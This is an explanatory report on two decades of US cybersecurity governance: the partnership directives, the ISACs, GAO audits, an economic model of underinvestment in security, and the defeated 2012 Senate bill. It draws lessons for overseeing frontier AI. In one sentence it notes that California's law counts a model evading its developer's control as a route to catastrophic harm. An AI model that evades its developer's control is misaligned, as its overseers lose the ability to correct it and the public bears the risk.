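# What two decades of US cybersecurity governance teach about designing AI oversight

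## What is being compared, and how to draw a lesson from it

Cybersecurity governance is the set of laws, agencies and voluntary arrangements through which a government tries to protect computer systems, including many it does not own. The present US effort dates from 1998, when President Clinton directed federal agencies to work with private companies to protect essential services from physical and electronic attack. Government oversight of frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models, is much newer, but it starts from a similar position. Private companies own the systems and know far more about them than officials do, and a serious failure could hurt people who have never dealt with those companies. Writers on AI policy therefore often look to the cybersecurity record for guidance.

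### Private systems and public risk

A company normally guards its property for its own reasons, and the government has little cause to interfere unless the company's failure spreads to others. The Congressional Research Service's *Critical Infrastructure* (2026) describes one such failure that involved no attacker. In January 2019, on the coldest day of the year, a fire at a small natural gas pumping station in rural Michigan put the state's gas distribution system at risk of collapse. The governor sent an emergency alert asking residents to turn down their thermostats, and carmakers temporarily stopped production. The utility's own investigation found that staff had maintained the equipment properly and that high winds had made a routine venting of gas dangerous.

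The utility paid for its lost equipment and business. Other companies bore their own losses, which are the reason for government interest. A firm deciding how much to spend on security weighs the damage it would suffer itself, so it can act sensibly and still spend too little from the public's point of view. A 2011 study that the Congressional Research Service cites found that a company's own cost-benefit analysis mattered most in its decisions to reduce risk, and that many owners believed the government would, or should, cover the wider social costs of a terrorist attack.

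In 2001, after the September 11 attacks, Congress defined critical infrastructure as systems and assets, physical or virtual, "so vital to the United States" that their loss would debilitate security, the economy, or public health or safety. Federal policy divides it into 16 sectors, including energy, water, financial services, health care and communications. Private companies own most of it, according to *Cybersecurity Regulations* (2026), a review by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress. Each sector has a lead agency, such as the Treasury for financial services. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), part of the Department of Homeland Security since 2018, coordinates the work across sectors.

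The definition leaves it unclear whether some assets count as critical infrastructure. When the department asked states to nominate important assets, its database grew from 160 entries in 2003 to 77,069 in 2006, and included petting zoos and water parks alongside dams and nuclear plants. San Francisco entered its entire light rail system as one asset, while New York entered subway stations individually. A stricter priority list, which Congress ordered in 2007, held 1,404 assets in May 2021. Any claim about the share of critical infrastructure that a policy protects therefore depends heavily on which list is used.

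### Frontier AI models and their developers

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which California's governor requested, describes foundation models as general-purpose systems that take large amounts of data and computing power to produce and can support many different applications. Frontier models are the most capable of these. The report's examples, as of March 2025, included Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, OpenAI's o3 and DeepSeek's R1, all of which newer models have since overtaken.

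A definition that moves with the state of the art works badly in law, because a company needs to know beforehand whether a rule applies to it. The State of California's *California SB 53* (2025) uses a fixed threshold, defining a frontier model as a foundation model trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, including later fine-tuning. Its heaviest duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. The White House's executive order of 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, instead has the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) designate a "covered frontier model" according to its performance on classified tests of cyber capability. A smaller model that is good at hacking could therefore be covered only by the federal order, and a very large model that is bad at hacking only by the Californian law.

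Only a few companies work at the frontier of AI. PBS named Anthropic, OpenAI and Google as examples of "frontier labs". The case for public interest in their work is similar to the case for public interest in a gas utility, since most victims of a catastrophe would have no connection to the developer. California's law addresses catastrophic risk, meaning the risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in property damage. The model must have contributed in one of several ways, such as giving expert-level help with a biological weapon, carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or evading its developer's control.

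### The tools of oversight

A government body can have tools of very different strength. The table orders them from those a company may ignore to the permission it needs to operate.

| Tool | The company's position | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Advice | It may take the advice or leave it | CISA's security advisers help infrastructure operators find weaknesses, at no charge |
| Information sharing | It may pass on threat data, with legal protection if it does | The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 (the 2015 information-sharing law) limits companies' liability for sharing |
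| Duty to report | It must tell the authorities about certain incidents | California gives frontier developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident, and 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
| Power to demand information | It must answer a specific demand | Since 2021 CISA has been able to subpoena internet providers to learn who runs a vulnerable system |
| Binding standard with audit | It must meet a standard, and inspectors check | CISA inspectors enforced anti-terrorism standards at chemical facilities until the programme lapsed in July 2023 |
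| Licence | It needs permission before it starts | The Nuclear Regulatory Commission licenses civilian reactors |

The ranking is by compulsion, which is a different thing from effect. A trusted adviser may prevent more damage than a standard that nobody enforces. Agencies also leave strong powers unused: the Transportation Security Administration had authority over pipeline security for years and preferred voluntary cooperation, until a ransomware attack on the Colonial Pipeline Company disrupted fuel supplies in 2021. (Ransomware locks a victim's files until the victim pays.)

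CISA mostly uses the weaker tools with private companies. The federal order of June 2026 sets up a voluntary arrangement in which frontier AI developers can give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. The White House added that nothing in that part of the order authorises compulsory licensing. Congress could still create a licence by statute.

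### Coverage, compliance and harm

One can judge an oversight policy by its coverage (how many organisations it reaches), by compliance (how many of them follow it), or by whether harm falls. Coverage is the easiest to count. GAO found 117 federal cybersecurity regulations for private entities, from 37 agencies, across nine critical infrastructure sectors. This count shows that agencies have issued many rules, but we can't tell from it whether a given water company has fixed its software.

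Compliance comes closer, but it has a weakness. Scott (2024) illustrates it in *Counting the Costs in Cybersecurity* with multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity such as a one-time code. Wider use almost certainly makes break-ins harder, but nobody knows how widespread it has to be before losses drop noticeably, or how far they would drop, and attackers keep looking for ways around it. Scott concludes that adoption rates describe the state of the system, and that policymakers should care about them only so far as they change the damage done.

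Officials have disagreed openly about whether anyone can measure that damage. GAO's *Cybersecurity* (2024) faulted the March 2023 national cybersecurity strategy for lacking outcome measures. The Office of the National Cyber Director, the White House office responsible for the strategy, answered that "such measures do not currently exist in the cybersecurity field in general." GAO's auditors disagreed, pointing out that the Treasury already collects data on the number and value of ransomware incidents, which totaled about $886 million for 2021. Their recommendation was still open in August 2025. The auditors were right that a usable number exists, but it leaves out the many incidents that the Treasury never learns about.

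FBI agents spent seven months inside the networks of Hive, a ransomware gang, which gave them a rare view of victims who had never contacted them. The bureau's director estimated that only 20 per cent had reported to law enforcement, according to Axios' *FBI wants more ransomware victims to report attacks* (2023). Companies keep quiet because they fear liability and do not want to look vulnerable, according to Fuller's *Report Calls for Creation of National Information Clearinghouse for Cybercrime Data* (2025), which announced a study requested by Congress. At least 13 federal agencies collect cybercrime data, without shared definitions. The study, the National Academies' *Cybercrime Classification and Measurement* (2025), concluded that an exact count from any single source is infeasible.

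Under-reporting makes totals too small, and it can also reverse the apparent trend. Suppose that 1,000 companies suffer a cyberattack in a year and one in five reports it, which makes 200 reports. A new law then cuts the number of companies attacked to 500 and raises the reporting rate to 60 per cent. The authorities now receive 300 reports, so cybercrime appears to have risen by half when it actually fell by half.

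Even with a perfect count, we could not observe what would have happened without the policy. Losses may fall after a new rule because the police broke up a gang or attackers moved on to another industry. They may also rise after a good rule, but by less than they would have without it. It would help to compare companies covered by a rule with similar companies that are not, before and after it takes effect, but agencies have seldom gathered data on both groups. The Congressional Research Service found that rigorous studies of the voluntary partnerships were scarce. In 2023 GAO found that only one sector lead agency, the Environmental Protection Agency, had procedures for tracking whether its efforts worked. Policies meant to prevent rare disasters are even harder to evaluate, because ten years without one are about as consistent with luck as with a successful policy. It is therefore much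 easier to show from the US record that a policy failed to reach companies or change their behavior than that it made anyone safer.

### When an old failure is a guide to a new case

The larger literature comparing AI with nuclear weapons has faced the objection that the two are too different for the comparison to be useful. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviewed 43 of these works and concluded that the objection holds against some uses of the comparison but not others. Copying a policy from one field to another requires much closer similarity between them than taking a warning from a failure does.

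One of Hatz's cases is the Baruch Plan, the American proposal after the Second World War to place dangerous nuclear activities under an international body. Boudreaux and colleagues, whose work Hatz reviews, argue that the Soviet Union rejected it because it looked like an attempt to make American dominance permanent. They infer that an AI agreement that locks in one country's lead will look just as unfair to its rivals. This lesson holds as long as a rival expects to lose from the agreement, even if AI does not resemble a bomb.

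We can apply the lesson of an earlier failure to a new case if the cause of that failure is also present there. A general resemblance between the two cases is not enough. For example, hacked companies stay silent because they fear embarrassment and liability. An AI developer whose model has done damage has reason to fear both, so the lesson applies to AI too. But if a programme failed because a small staff could not visit thousands of water utilities, we could learn little from it about overseeing a field with a handful of leading developers.

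Finding the cause of a failure is usually the hard part. Officials at the sector lead agencies told GAO in 2023 that they struggled to learn what was happening in their sectors because companies took part voluntarily and the agencies had little or no money set aside for the work. The failure looks the same whichever cause is to blame, but someone who blames the voluntary arrangement will want compulsory powers for AI oversight, while someone who blames the budget will want a larger one.

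Successful policies need the same scrutiny before anyone borrows them. Vermeer (2024), in *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance*, suggests that an international structure like the one for nuclear technology may suit AI if AI poses serious risks of broad harm, takes substantial resources to acquire and use, and relies on physical assets that governments can monitor. If the risks prove minimal, the light governance of the internet may be a better precedent. The choice depends on facts about AI that people still dispute.

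### Cybersecurity as a model and as a warning

Commentators have drawn opposite lessons from the same history. Stewart Gloster and Bruce (2025), in *What AI Policy Can Learn From Cyber*, treat cybersecurity as a model. Stewart Gloster is a former deputy national cyber director, and the two argue that rules pushed engineers to invent better defences. Their main example is zero trust architecture, in which a network treats every request for access as suspect until it has verified the user. Older designs trusted anyone already inside the network's boundary, but cloud computing and remote work had dissolved that boundary. Federal guidance and purchasing policy then encouraged the new design. The change therefore had two causes, since engineers would have needed to replace the old design even without federal action. Stewart Gloster and Bruce make a fair case that regulation and invention can coexist,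 but they do not show how much of the invention was due to regulation, or that losses fell.

Others see cybersecurity governance as a warning, and some of them blame its slowness. The UN began discussing cybersecurity in 1998 but did not establish that international law applies in cyberspace until 2015, according to Stanford FSI's *Big Frameworks Won’t Fix AI’s Global Governance Gaps*, an article by a former South Korean delegate to the talks. A technical UN group on vehicle safety took up the cybersecurity of cars in 2018 and had a binding standard, with audits, in 2020. For AI, the delegate recommends amending existing rules field by field.

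Frazier (2026), in *AI Cyber Risks Are Testing the Office Built to Coordinate Them*, blames divided authority: "Cyber threats punish fragmented authority." Congress created the National Cyber Director in 2021 to pull federal cyber policy together, but gave the office few powers of its own. In May 2026 President Trump withdrew an order on AI and cyber risk hours before the signing, without advance notice to the director or to the Treasury secretary, who had pushed for action. Trump signed a version of the order on 2 June, the day Frazier's article appeared. This addresses the complaint about inaction but does little to address the one about fragmentation, since the order puts the Treasury, the NSA and CISA jointly in charge of its frontier-model provisions and gives the National Cyber Director a consulting role.

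The sharpest disagreement is over whether many authorities are better than one. Stewart Gloster and Bruce want a federal baseline, but they also think progress often begins in the patchwork of state laws, and they credit California and New York with raising standards nationally. Frazier sees scattered responsibility as the recurring problem. Both views can be right for different tasks. States can try out different minimum standards and learn from each other over several years. But when a model finds software flaws faster than companies can repair them, the response has to come within days, and somebody has to be in charge of it.

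## 1998–2008: Partnership with industry instead of rules

The divided authority that Frazier complains of was part of the original design. In 1996 President Clinton appointed a commission on threats to critical infrastructure, and in October 1997 it called for a national system to detect and warn of computer attacks, according to GAO's *Critical Infrastructure Protection* (2001). Clinton responded in May 1998 with *Presidential Decision Directive/NSC-63*, usually called Directive 63. It paired each industry with a federal department but gave those departments no new power over companies.

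The policy assumed that the owners of a power grid or a bank's network know far better than federal officials how it works and where it is weak. It also assumed that the market would reward owners for protecting these systems, since they lose money when the systems fail. The government knew more about attackers through its police and intelligence agencies, so its job would be to bring companies together, pass on warnings and set a good example by securing its own computers. Officials also had a practical reason to seek companies' help, since private owners held about 85 per cent of critical infrastructure, according to the estimate in GAO (2007).

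### Directive 63 and its five-year goal

Clinton's directive gave the country until May 2003 to be able to protect its critical infrastructure from deliberate attacks that would seriously weaken the government, the economy or essential services. Any interruption had to be "brief, infrequent, manageable, geographically isolated" and do minimal harm. The directive gave no figures for "brief" or "infrequent", which would have made it hard to tell in 2003 whether the country had met the goal. It also covered physical attacks, but officials carrying it out concentrated on hackers, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Critical Infrastructures*.

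Market incentives were to be the "first choice" for reaching the goal. Agencies could regulate only after a "material failure of the market" to protect people's health, safety or well-being, and even then had to consider alternatives such as economic incentives or better information for companies. The White House preferred voluntary participation and wanted to avoid new regulation as far as feasible.

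Each lead department appointed a senior official, who was to find someone to speak for the industry. Together they would assess the industry's weaknesses, recommend how to fix them, and plan for detecting attacks and recovering from them. A national coordinator in the White House would combine the results into a single plan, but had no authority to direct the departments. Clinton was stricter with federal agencies than with companies, which had no deadline for protecting their systems. Every agency had 180 days to write a plan for protecting its own systems and two years to carry it out.

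### The FBI's warning center

Directive 63 relied on two kinds of organisation to move information between government and industry. One was the National Infrastructure Protection Center, which the FBI had opened in February 1998. Its staff were to collect reports of attacks, analyse them and warn those at risk. The other was the Information Sharing and Analysis Center (ISAC), an industry body through which companies exchange information about threats. The directive described a single ISAC, modelled partly on the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, with no regulatory or police role. It left the design to the private sector, and industries then built separate ISACs.

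GAO examined the FBI's center in early 2001. In three years, the center had issued 81 warnings and similar notices, and most of the warnings were about attacks already under way. It had 13 of the 24 analysts its officials thought they needed. The CIA was supposed to supply the head of analysis and warning, but the post had been vacant for about half of the center's existence. The lead departments and their industry partners were supposed to study the weak points of eight industries, but they had partly completed three studies, and the center had received none.

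Companies shared little information with the center. Four ISACs existed by then. The one for electric power exchanged information with the FBI, two others received information but sent none, and the fourth was too new for GAO to judge. The main justification for the partnership policy was that owners know their systems best, but FBI field offices had listed more than 5,000 "key assets" around the country, generally without involving the owners. The list may therefore have missed the assets that the owners considered most important.

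The center did better at supporting criminal investigations, for which it produced more than 250 technical reports in 1999 and 2000. GAO traced much of the slow progress in its other work to confusion about the center's role and to other agencies that had not provided the staff and information they were supposed to. Better management could have fixed both problems, but even a fully staffed center could not have forced companies to share information, and some had reason to hesitate before telling a criminal investigation agency about their weaknesses.

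### What the ISACs achieved

ISACs spread quickly, considering that no law required them. By the time GAO published *Critical Infrastructure Protection* (2004), most sectors had at least one, although agriculture and health care were still working on theirs. The ISACs differed considerably in who paid for them and whom they reached.

| ISAC | Founded | Reach in 2004 | Main funding |
|---|---|---|---|
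| Financial services | October 1999 | 200 members, representing 90 per cent of the sector's assets | Membership fees |
| Electric power | October 2000 | More than 90 per cent of the members of the industry's reliability council | The reliability council |
| Oil and gas | November 2001 | More than 80 members, representing 85 per cent of the sector | Grants from the Department of Energy |
| Food | February 2002 | More than 40 trade associations | None |
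| Chemicals | April 2002 | 285 businesses, representing 90 per cent of the sector | An emergency center run by the industry's trade association |

These percentages are high, but they measure membership, and members do not have to share anything. Some also give more weight to large firms. Two hundred institutions can hold 90 per cent of the financial sector's assets even if most small banks are not members. The food ISAC's members worried about privacy, so it could not analyse threats itself and depended on the Department of Homeland Security to do so.

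The ISACs complained that the government gave them too little information, and that much of it was too vague or too late to act on. They also withheld information themselves. The financial services ISAC, for example, gave the government and police no access to its database. A council representing 11 ISACs said sharing was difficult because the benefits are often hard to see, while the risks and costs are direct and foreseeable. Directive 63 had called for a study of companies' legal liability when they share information, but Congress did not pass broad protection until the 2015 information-sharing law.

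Ten ISACs told GAO that they needed government money for purposes including startup, daily operations and recruiting members. This counts against the theory that the market would reward security, but it doesn't mean the ISACs were useless, because a warning that one bank shares may help other banks a great deal without earning the first bank anything. The department had no plan for sharing information with the ISACs and no date for completing one.

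### The 2003 strategy and Directive 7

President Bush kept the approach after the attacks of September 2001. The White House's *The National Strategy to Secure Cyberspace*, published in February 2003, declared that federal regulation would "not become a primary means of securing cyberspace." The administration expected the market to provide the main pressure to improve security. The government would convene companies, share information about threats and look for a "tragedy of the commons", in which people pursuing their own interests damage something they all depend on. It would intervene only when the benefits exceeded the costs.

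The administration argued against regulation because rules telling every corporation how to configure its systems would settle at the lowest common denominator and soon be outdated. Such rules could also make companies' systems more alike, which would help attackers because the same flaw would then appear in all of them. These are good objections to detailed technical rules, but they are much weaker against a rule that requires a result, such as restoring water service within a day, and lets the company choose the method.

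Critics thought the strategy too weak to change anything. In *American Cyberspace*, the security expert Bruce Schneier (2003) complained that its drafters had sought consensus and so avoided the hard choices. In *Cyber Plans Future Bleak*, Fisher (2003) reported the more specific objection that the final version concentrated on the government's own security and offered companies few incentives. The lack of incentives was a serious gap because the policy relied on them instead of rules.

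Directive 63's deadline passed in May 2003. That December, Bush replaced the directive with the White House's *Homeland Security Presidential Directive/HSPD-7* (2003), or Directive 7. Clinton had wanted to "swiftly eliminate any significant vulnerability" to attack. Bush accepted that nobody could protect all critical infrastructure everywhere and aimed instead to make attacks harder and less damaging, which was more realistic but no easier to measure.

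Directive 7 divided the sectors among lead agencies again. The Treasury kept banking, the Department of Energy kept power, oil and gas, and the Environmental Protection Agency kept water. The new Department of Homeland Security took charge of information technology, telecommunications, chemicals and transport, including pipelines. The 2003 strategy had assigned chemicals to the Environmental Protection Agency only ten months earlier, and the Department of Transportation had been responsible for pipelines in 1998. Companies that knew one department's officials would have had to build new relationships at another.

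Directive 7 required the lead agencies to "collaborate" with companies, "conduct or facilitate" assessments of weaknesses and "encourage" risk management. It gave them no new legal powers, though agencies that already regulated their industries could continue to do so. The protection a sector received therefore depended partly on laws Congress had passed long before hacking was a concern.

### GAO's review of the sector plans

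Bush ordered the department to produce a national protection plan within a year. It issued the final version in June 2006, about 18 months late, and the lead agencies then had six months to write a plan for each of 17 sectors. GAO's *Critical Infrastructure Protection* (2007) checked these sector plans against 30 cybersecurity criteria drawn from the department's guidance. No plan fully met all 30. The chemical sector's plan met 23, banking's 19, agriculture and food's 10, and commercial facilities' 8.

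The plans were strongest on administration. All 17 fully described how the sector would govern its research and how the lead agency would manage its duties. Only seven fully described a way to work out the consequences of a cyberattack, and only three fully described incentives for companies to assess their own risks voluntarily, though the policy depended on those voluntary assessments.

Department officials said these were early efforts, and sectors whose companies had worked together longer had generally produced better plans. Energy fits this explanation, but banking fits it less well because its ISAC was the oldest in GAO's table, two and a half years older than the chemical sector's. The department had helped the chemical sector with the cyber part of its plan, and that help may have mattered more than experience.

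GAO reviewed only the written plans. It did not interview the lead agencies or companies, or check whether any network was secure, so a sector with a poor plan may have had good defences. But the planning did not improve much. GAO's follow-up, *Current Cyber Sector Specific Planning Approach Needs Reassessment*, found that the sectors still lacked plans that fully covered the main cyber criteria. Most lead agencies had also stopped updating the actions they had promised in 2007 and reporting progress on them.

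### Why companies spend too little on security

Companies underinvest in security partly because they don't count other people's losses when deciding what to spend, as the Michigan gas fire illustrated. Buyers also find it hard to see how secure a product is. Suppose two companies sell billing software to hospitals, with similar features and promises, but one has spent heavily on testing its code. If a hospital can't tell which product is safer, it has no reason to pay more for either, and the company that did the testing loses money on it. This problem persists with AI. A study of AI in five critical sectors, carried out by the sectors' own security chiefs, found that organisations cannot establish the testing history of the AI components they use, according to Larry Clinton, president of the Internet Security Alliance, an industry association. Clinton adds that there are too few competent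 independent assessors to check security claims.

A third difficulty is that a firm's safety depends on its partners. *Interdependent Security* (Kunreuther and Heal, 2002) introduced this problem using the example of airlines. An airline that screens its own passengers' bags can still lose a plane to an unscreened bag from another airline. The bomb that destroyed Pan Am flight 103 over Lockerbie in 1988 was in a bag from Malta that changed planes at Frankfurt and London, and nobody inspected it at either airport. Similarly, a hacker who has taken over one machine on a computer network can often reach the others connected to it.

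### A model with two firms

In a simple example, two identical firms have connected networks, and a breach costs the victim L = 100. Attackers breach an unprotected firm directly with probability p = 0.1. Protection costs c and removes this risk completely. However, if the partner is unprotected, an infection can also arrive through the partner with probability q = 0.4, and the firm's own protection can't stop it. A firm suffers the loss at most once.

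A firm's own protection is worth less when its partner is unprotected. If the partner is protected, an unprotected firm expects to lose pL = 10, so it should protect itself whenever c is below 10. If the partner is unprotected, an unprotected firm expects to lose pL + (1−p)qL = 10 + 36 = 46. If it protected itself, it would pay c and still expect to lose qL = 40 through its partner. Protection then saves only p(1−q)L = 6, so the firm should buy it only if c is below 6.

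The table gives the firm's expected total cost for two prices of protection.

| The firm's choice | Partner protected | Partner unprotected |
|---|---|---|
| Protect, when c = 7 | 7 | 47 |
| Protect, when c = 12 | 12 | 52 |
| Do not protect | 10 | 46 |

At a price of 7, two outcomes are stable. If both firms protect themselves, each pays 7, and a firm that stopped would raise its cost to 10. If neither does, each expects to lose 46, and a firm that started alone would raise its cost to 47. Two sensible firms can therefore stay in the much worse outcome because each expects the other to do nothing.

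Persuasion can solve this problem. A firm that thinks its partner will protect itself with probability r expects its own protection to save 6 + 4r. This exceeds the price of 7 when r is above one in four, so a firm will buy protection even if it fairly doubts that its partner will. Meetings, industry pledges and ISACs could give firms that much confidence, especially if partners can check on each other.

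At a price of 12, persuasion fails. Even a firm that is certain its partner is protected does better without protection, because its expected loss is 10 and protection costs 12. Both firms therefore go unprotected and each expects to lose 46, although each would pay only 12 if both protected themselves. A rule requiring protection would leave each firm better off by 34. A large enough subsidy could also work. If the government pays slightly more than 2 of the 12, the firms return to the situation with two stable outcomes and still need persuading. If it pays more than 6, each firm will protect itself whatever the other does.

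Making a careless firm pay for the harm it passes on would also work in principle. If its partner were protected, an unprotected firm would then face its own expected loss of 10 plus its partner's of 40, while protection would cost 12. In practice, the victim would have to show where the infection came from, which is often difficult. In an earlier working paper, Kunreuther and Heal concluded that insurance and liability would not necessarily be enough. They looked instead to regulation, taxation or coordination through bodies such as industry associations.

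More partners can make the problem worse. If each unprotected partner can infect the firm independently, the saving from protection falls from 6 with one such partner to 3.6 with two and about 0.8 with five. When protection costs 3, a firm will buy it once two or fewer of its partners are unprotected, so persuading a few well-connected firms first may be enough to bring in the rest.

On paper, federal policy allowed a rule in the harder case, where the price of protection is 12. At that price the market has failed in the sense of Directive 63, and the benefits of a rule exceed its costs, as the 2003 strategy required. But neither the directive nor the strategy's statement of principles explains how officials should recognise such a failure. To do so, they would have needed estimates of the price of protection and the chances of infection in each industry. Even in 2007, most sector plans had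 no complete method for estimating the effects of an attack.

The model also leaves out attackers who choose their targets. A burglar who meets a strong lock may try the house next door, so each owner's spending pushes risk onto others. *Multidefender Security Games* (2015) combined this effect with contagion in simulated networks. When the defenders' systems were weakly connected, dividing responsibility among more defenders tended to produce too much spending on security. When the systems were highly interdependent, dividing responsibility among a moderate number of defenders led to serious underinvestment, but dividing it among a very large number came close to the best outcome. We therefore can't assume that every industry spends too little on security.

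### The case for partnership

The best argument for partnership is that the government of 1998 lacked the staff and knowledge to write good rules. Its warning center had little more than half the analysts it needed, and the government did not know which assets mattered most to their owners. Its rules might have forced companies to spend money on the wrong defences. Regulation also discourages companies from sharing information, because fear of a penalty gives them one more reason to keep quiet. The ISACs told GAO that trust was sometimes harder to build when the lead agency was also the industry's regulator.

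Companies can also solve some of these problems themselves. *Cooperative Security Against Interdependent Risks* (2022) points out that most models in the tradition of Kunreuther and Heal assume each firm acts alone, whereas in practice firms do cooperate on security. In the two-firm example with a price of 12, the firms could sign a contract in which each promises to protect itself, and both would gain 34 without a regulator. A large manufacturer can make security a condition of buying from a supplier. Such contracts are much harder to arrange among thousands of firms that share a network and have never dealt with one another.

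The Internet Security Alliance accepts that the market alone does not provide enough security. Larry Clinton of the alliance argues that a firm cannot capture much of the benefit of its own security, which goes to its partners, its industry and the wider network. He also argues that private companies did not build their businesses to withstand attacks by foreign states, so the government should pay for protection beyond what makes commercial sense. The alliance's proposals include preference in government purchasing, protection from lawsuits, a public backstop for cyber insurance, and tax breaks or grants for smaller firms. Clinton would also accept regulation if agencies removed duplicate rules and let any rule that failed a cost-benefit test expire.

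Economists use the same reasoning to justify regulation, so much of the disagreement is about who should pay. At a price of 12, a rule puts the whole cost on the firm, while a subsidy moves part of it to taxpayers. An industry association prefers the subsidy. The case for a subsidy is strongest for small water utilities and hospitals, which may not be able to afford what a rule requires.

A government that rewards secure companies still has to inspect them to know which ones are secure, and Clinton himself says there are too few assessors to do this. The first decade of partnership also didn't test incentives much. A few industries, such as electricity, received mandatory standards, but elsewhere the government mostly held meetings, issued warnings and asked companies for plans. The disappointing results are therefore better evidence against relying on persuasion than against paying companies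 to protect other people.

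## 2009–2015: Congress rejects standards and passes information sharing

In May 2009 President Obama promised that the administration would not dictate security standards to private companies. The White House changed course after security officials warned that attacks on American networks could be devastating, and it proposed legislation, which Congressional Digest dates to May 2011. The Senate's version, the Cybersecurity Act of 2012, would have set security standards across the critical sectors, but it failed twice. In 2015 Congress instead passed a law on sharing threat information, the part of the 2012 package that business groups had wanted.

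### The mandatory bill and the voluntary one

Joe Lieberman, an independent who chaired the Senate's Homeland Security committee, introduced the first version, S. 2105, in February 2012. His co-sponsors were Susan Collins, the committee's senior Republican, and the Democrats Jay Rockefeller and Dianne Feinstein. The U.S. Senate's *Cybersecurity Act of 2012* gave the Secretary of Homeland Security 90 days to identify the sectors at greatest immediate risk. The department would then designate only those systems whose failure would be catastrophic. A critique by the conservative Heritage Foundation, *Senate Cybersecurity Bill*, lists the three tests as the loss of life-sustaining services, catastrophic economic damage and a severe weakening of national security.

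Owners of designated systems would have had to meet performance-based rules, which set a required result and let the company choose the method. They would have had to certify their compliance every year or submit to an outside assessment, with civil penalties for failure, according to Mondaq (2012). These duties fell on owners alone because the bill's definition of an owner expressly excluded contractors that ran a system or supplied its software. A water utility would therefore have been responsible for flaws in products it had not written.

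The sponsors concluded that they could not get 60 votes for compulsory standards, and in July they introduced a weaker bill, S. 3414.

| | February bill (S. 2105) | July bill (S. 3414) |
|---|---|---|
| Who sets the standard | The Secretary of Homeland Security, in consultation with industry | Industry councils propose practices, and a federal council adopts or amends them |
| Duty on owners | They must comply if the department designates their system | They may join a voluntary programme and choose their own measures |
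| Pressure to comply | Annual certification or outside assessment, with civil penalties | No penalty for staying out, but existing regulators may make the practices mandatory |
| Reward | Protection from punitive damages | The same protection, faster security clearances and priority technical help |

The July bill was less voluntary than its supporters suggested. Agencies that already regulated an industry could have made the practices binding, and any agency that declined would have had to explain why to Congress, according to the Congressional Research Service's *S.3414 CRS Summary* (2012). If an industry proposed no practices, the federal council would have written them. Owners of the most critical systems would also have had to report significant incidents. Congress did not enact such a duty until the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022 (CIRCIA).

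### Two votes in the Senate

Supporters of a contested bill normally need 60 of the 100 senators to end debate. On 26 July 2012 the Senate voted 84 to 11 to take up the July bill, according to Voteview's *112th Congress > Senate > Vote 420* (2012). On 2 August the vote to end debate was 52 to 46, eight short of 60, as the Congressional Record's *Cloture Motion* (2012) shows. The sponsors tried again on 14 November, after the election, and fell short again with a vote of 51 to 47. That day's debate is in the Congressional Record's *Cybersecurity Act of 2012* (2012).

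The bill had a majority both times. Five Republicans voted with the sponsors in August and four in November, while five Democrats opposed the bill each time. The Democratic leader, Harry Reid, also voted no in August, but only to keep the right to call a second vote. Even if every Democrat had been present and in favour in November, the sponsors would have had just 57 votes. They needed more Republicans, and making the standards voluntary had not won over enough.

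### The Chamber's objections

Reid blamed the US Chamber of Commerce, the country's largest business federation. He told the Senate in August that the Chamber had opposed the first bill because it was mandatory and then opposed the voluntary one as well (Congressional Record, 2012). In a letter to senators on the day of the November vote, the Chamber warned that the federal council would gain "overwhelming authority" over how businesses protected their computers. It expected companies to move staff and money from fighting attackers to complying with rules that would be out of date as soon as officials wrote them.

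The last objection was weak, because companies in the programme could choose and change their own measures. The Chamber had better reason to worry about federal authority, since regulators could make the practices compulsory. It also wanted fuller protection from lawsuits and objected to a provision that seemed likely to make companies disclose attacks publicly. Feinstein said the sponsors had asked the Chamber to send better wording on legal immunity and the Chamber never did. The Chamber ended its letter by warning senators that it might count the vote in its annual scorecard.

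Senator Chuck Grassley, a Republican, doubted that Homeland Security could do the job. He said that its programme for securing chemical plants had cost nearly $500 million, and that after five years the department had only begun to approve security plans for more than 4,000 facilities. This objection was harder to answer than the Chamber's. A regulator that took years to approve fences and gates was unlikely to keep up with hackers, and neither version of the bill guaranteed the department better staff.

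### The sponsors' case

Lieberman and Feinstein argued mainly from recent attacks. Two weeks after the August vote, a virus called Shamoon erased the hard drives of 30,000 computers at Saudi Aramco, the state oil company. In the autumn, attackers flooded the websites of large American banks with traffic for weeks, slowing some and knocking others offline. Homeland Security had received reports of more than 50,000 attacks in five months, including 86 on critical infrastructure networks. Defense Secretary Leon Panetta warned of a "cyber Pearl Harbor" that could derail trains, poison water supplies or shut down the power grid.

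These examples showed that attackers were capable and willing. They were weaker evidence that this bill would have stopped the attacks, since the banks were among the best-defended companies in the country and already had regulators. None of the attacks had killed anyone in the United States. Senator Barbara Mikulski argued that if Congress waited for a disaster, it would overreact and over-regulate. That is a sensible argument for acting early, but senators would have had to impose visible costs to prevent a harm that voters had not yet seen.

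### Privacy and the rival House bill

Both parties wanted companies to share more information about attacks, but they disagreed about who in government should receive it. The House had passed its own bill, H.R. 3523, in April 2012. It covered sharing between companies and the intelligence agencies (Congressional Research Service, 2012) and contained no security standards. Civil liberties groups objected that the bill would let companies give customers' private data to the NSA, part of the military, and protect them from lawsuits for doing so. Obama's advisers recommended a veto.

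The Senate sponsors responded by requiring a civilian exchange, probably at Homeland Security, and by limiting how police could use the data. The head of the NSA and the director of the American Civil Liberties Union both praised this arrangement. But information reaching the exchange would pass automatically and immediately to other agencies, including the Defense Department. Feinstein cited this to reassure a technology executive who wanted to send data straight to the military. The civilian exchange therefore protected privacy less than it seemed to, and privacy depended mainly on the rules for what data companies could send and what agencies could do with it.

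Republican critics proposed the SECURE IT Act, which would have let companies send information directly to defence agencies and given them broad immunity, without setting new standards. The US Chamber of Commerce and the Internet Security Alliance endorsed it. The Alliance argued that companies should be paid to protect others, which was consistent with supporting a bill that rewarded companies and required little in return.

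### Why the standards failed

The bill's costs would have fallen on companies that knew it would affect them and had an effective lobby. Its benefits would have gone to everyone who uses electricity or a bank, but few of those people had an opinion about it. The Chamber could therefore press senators much harder than the likely beneficiaries could. The Chamber's opposition doesn't fully explain the bill's failure, though, because it also claimed to want legislation and the sponsors had already given up their central demand.

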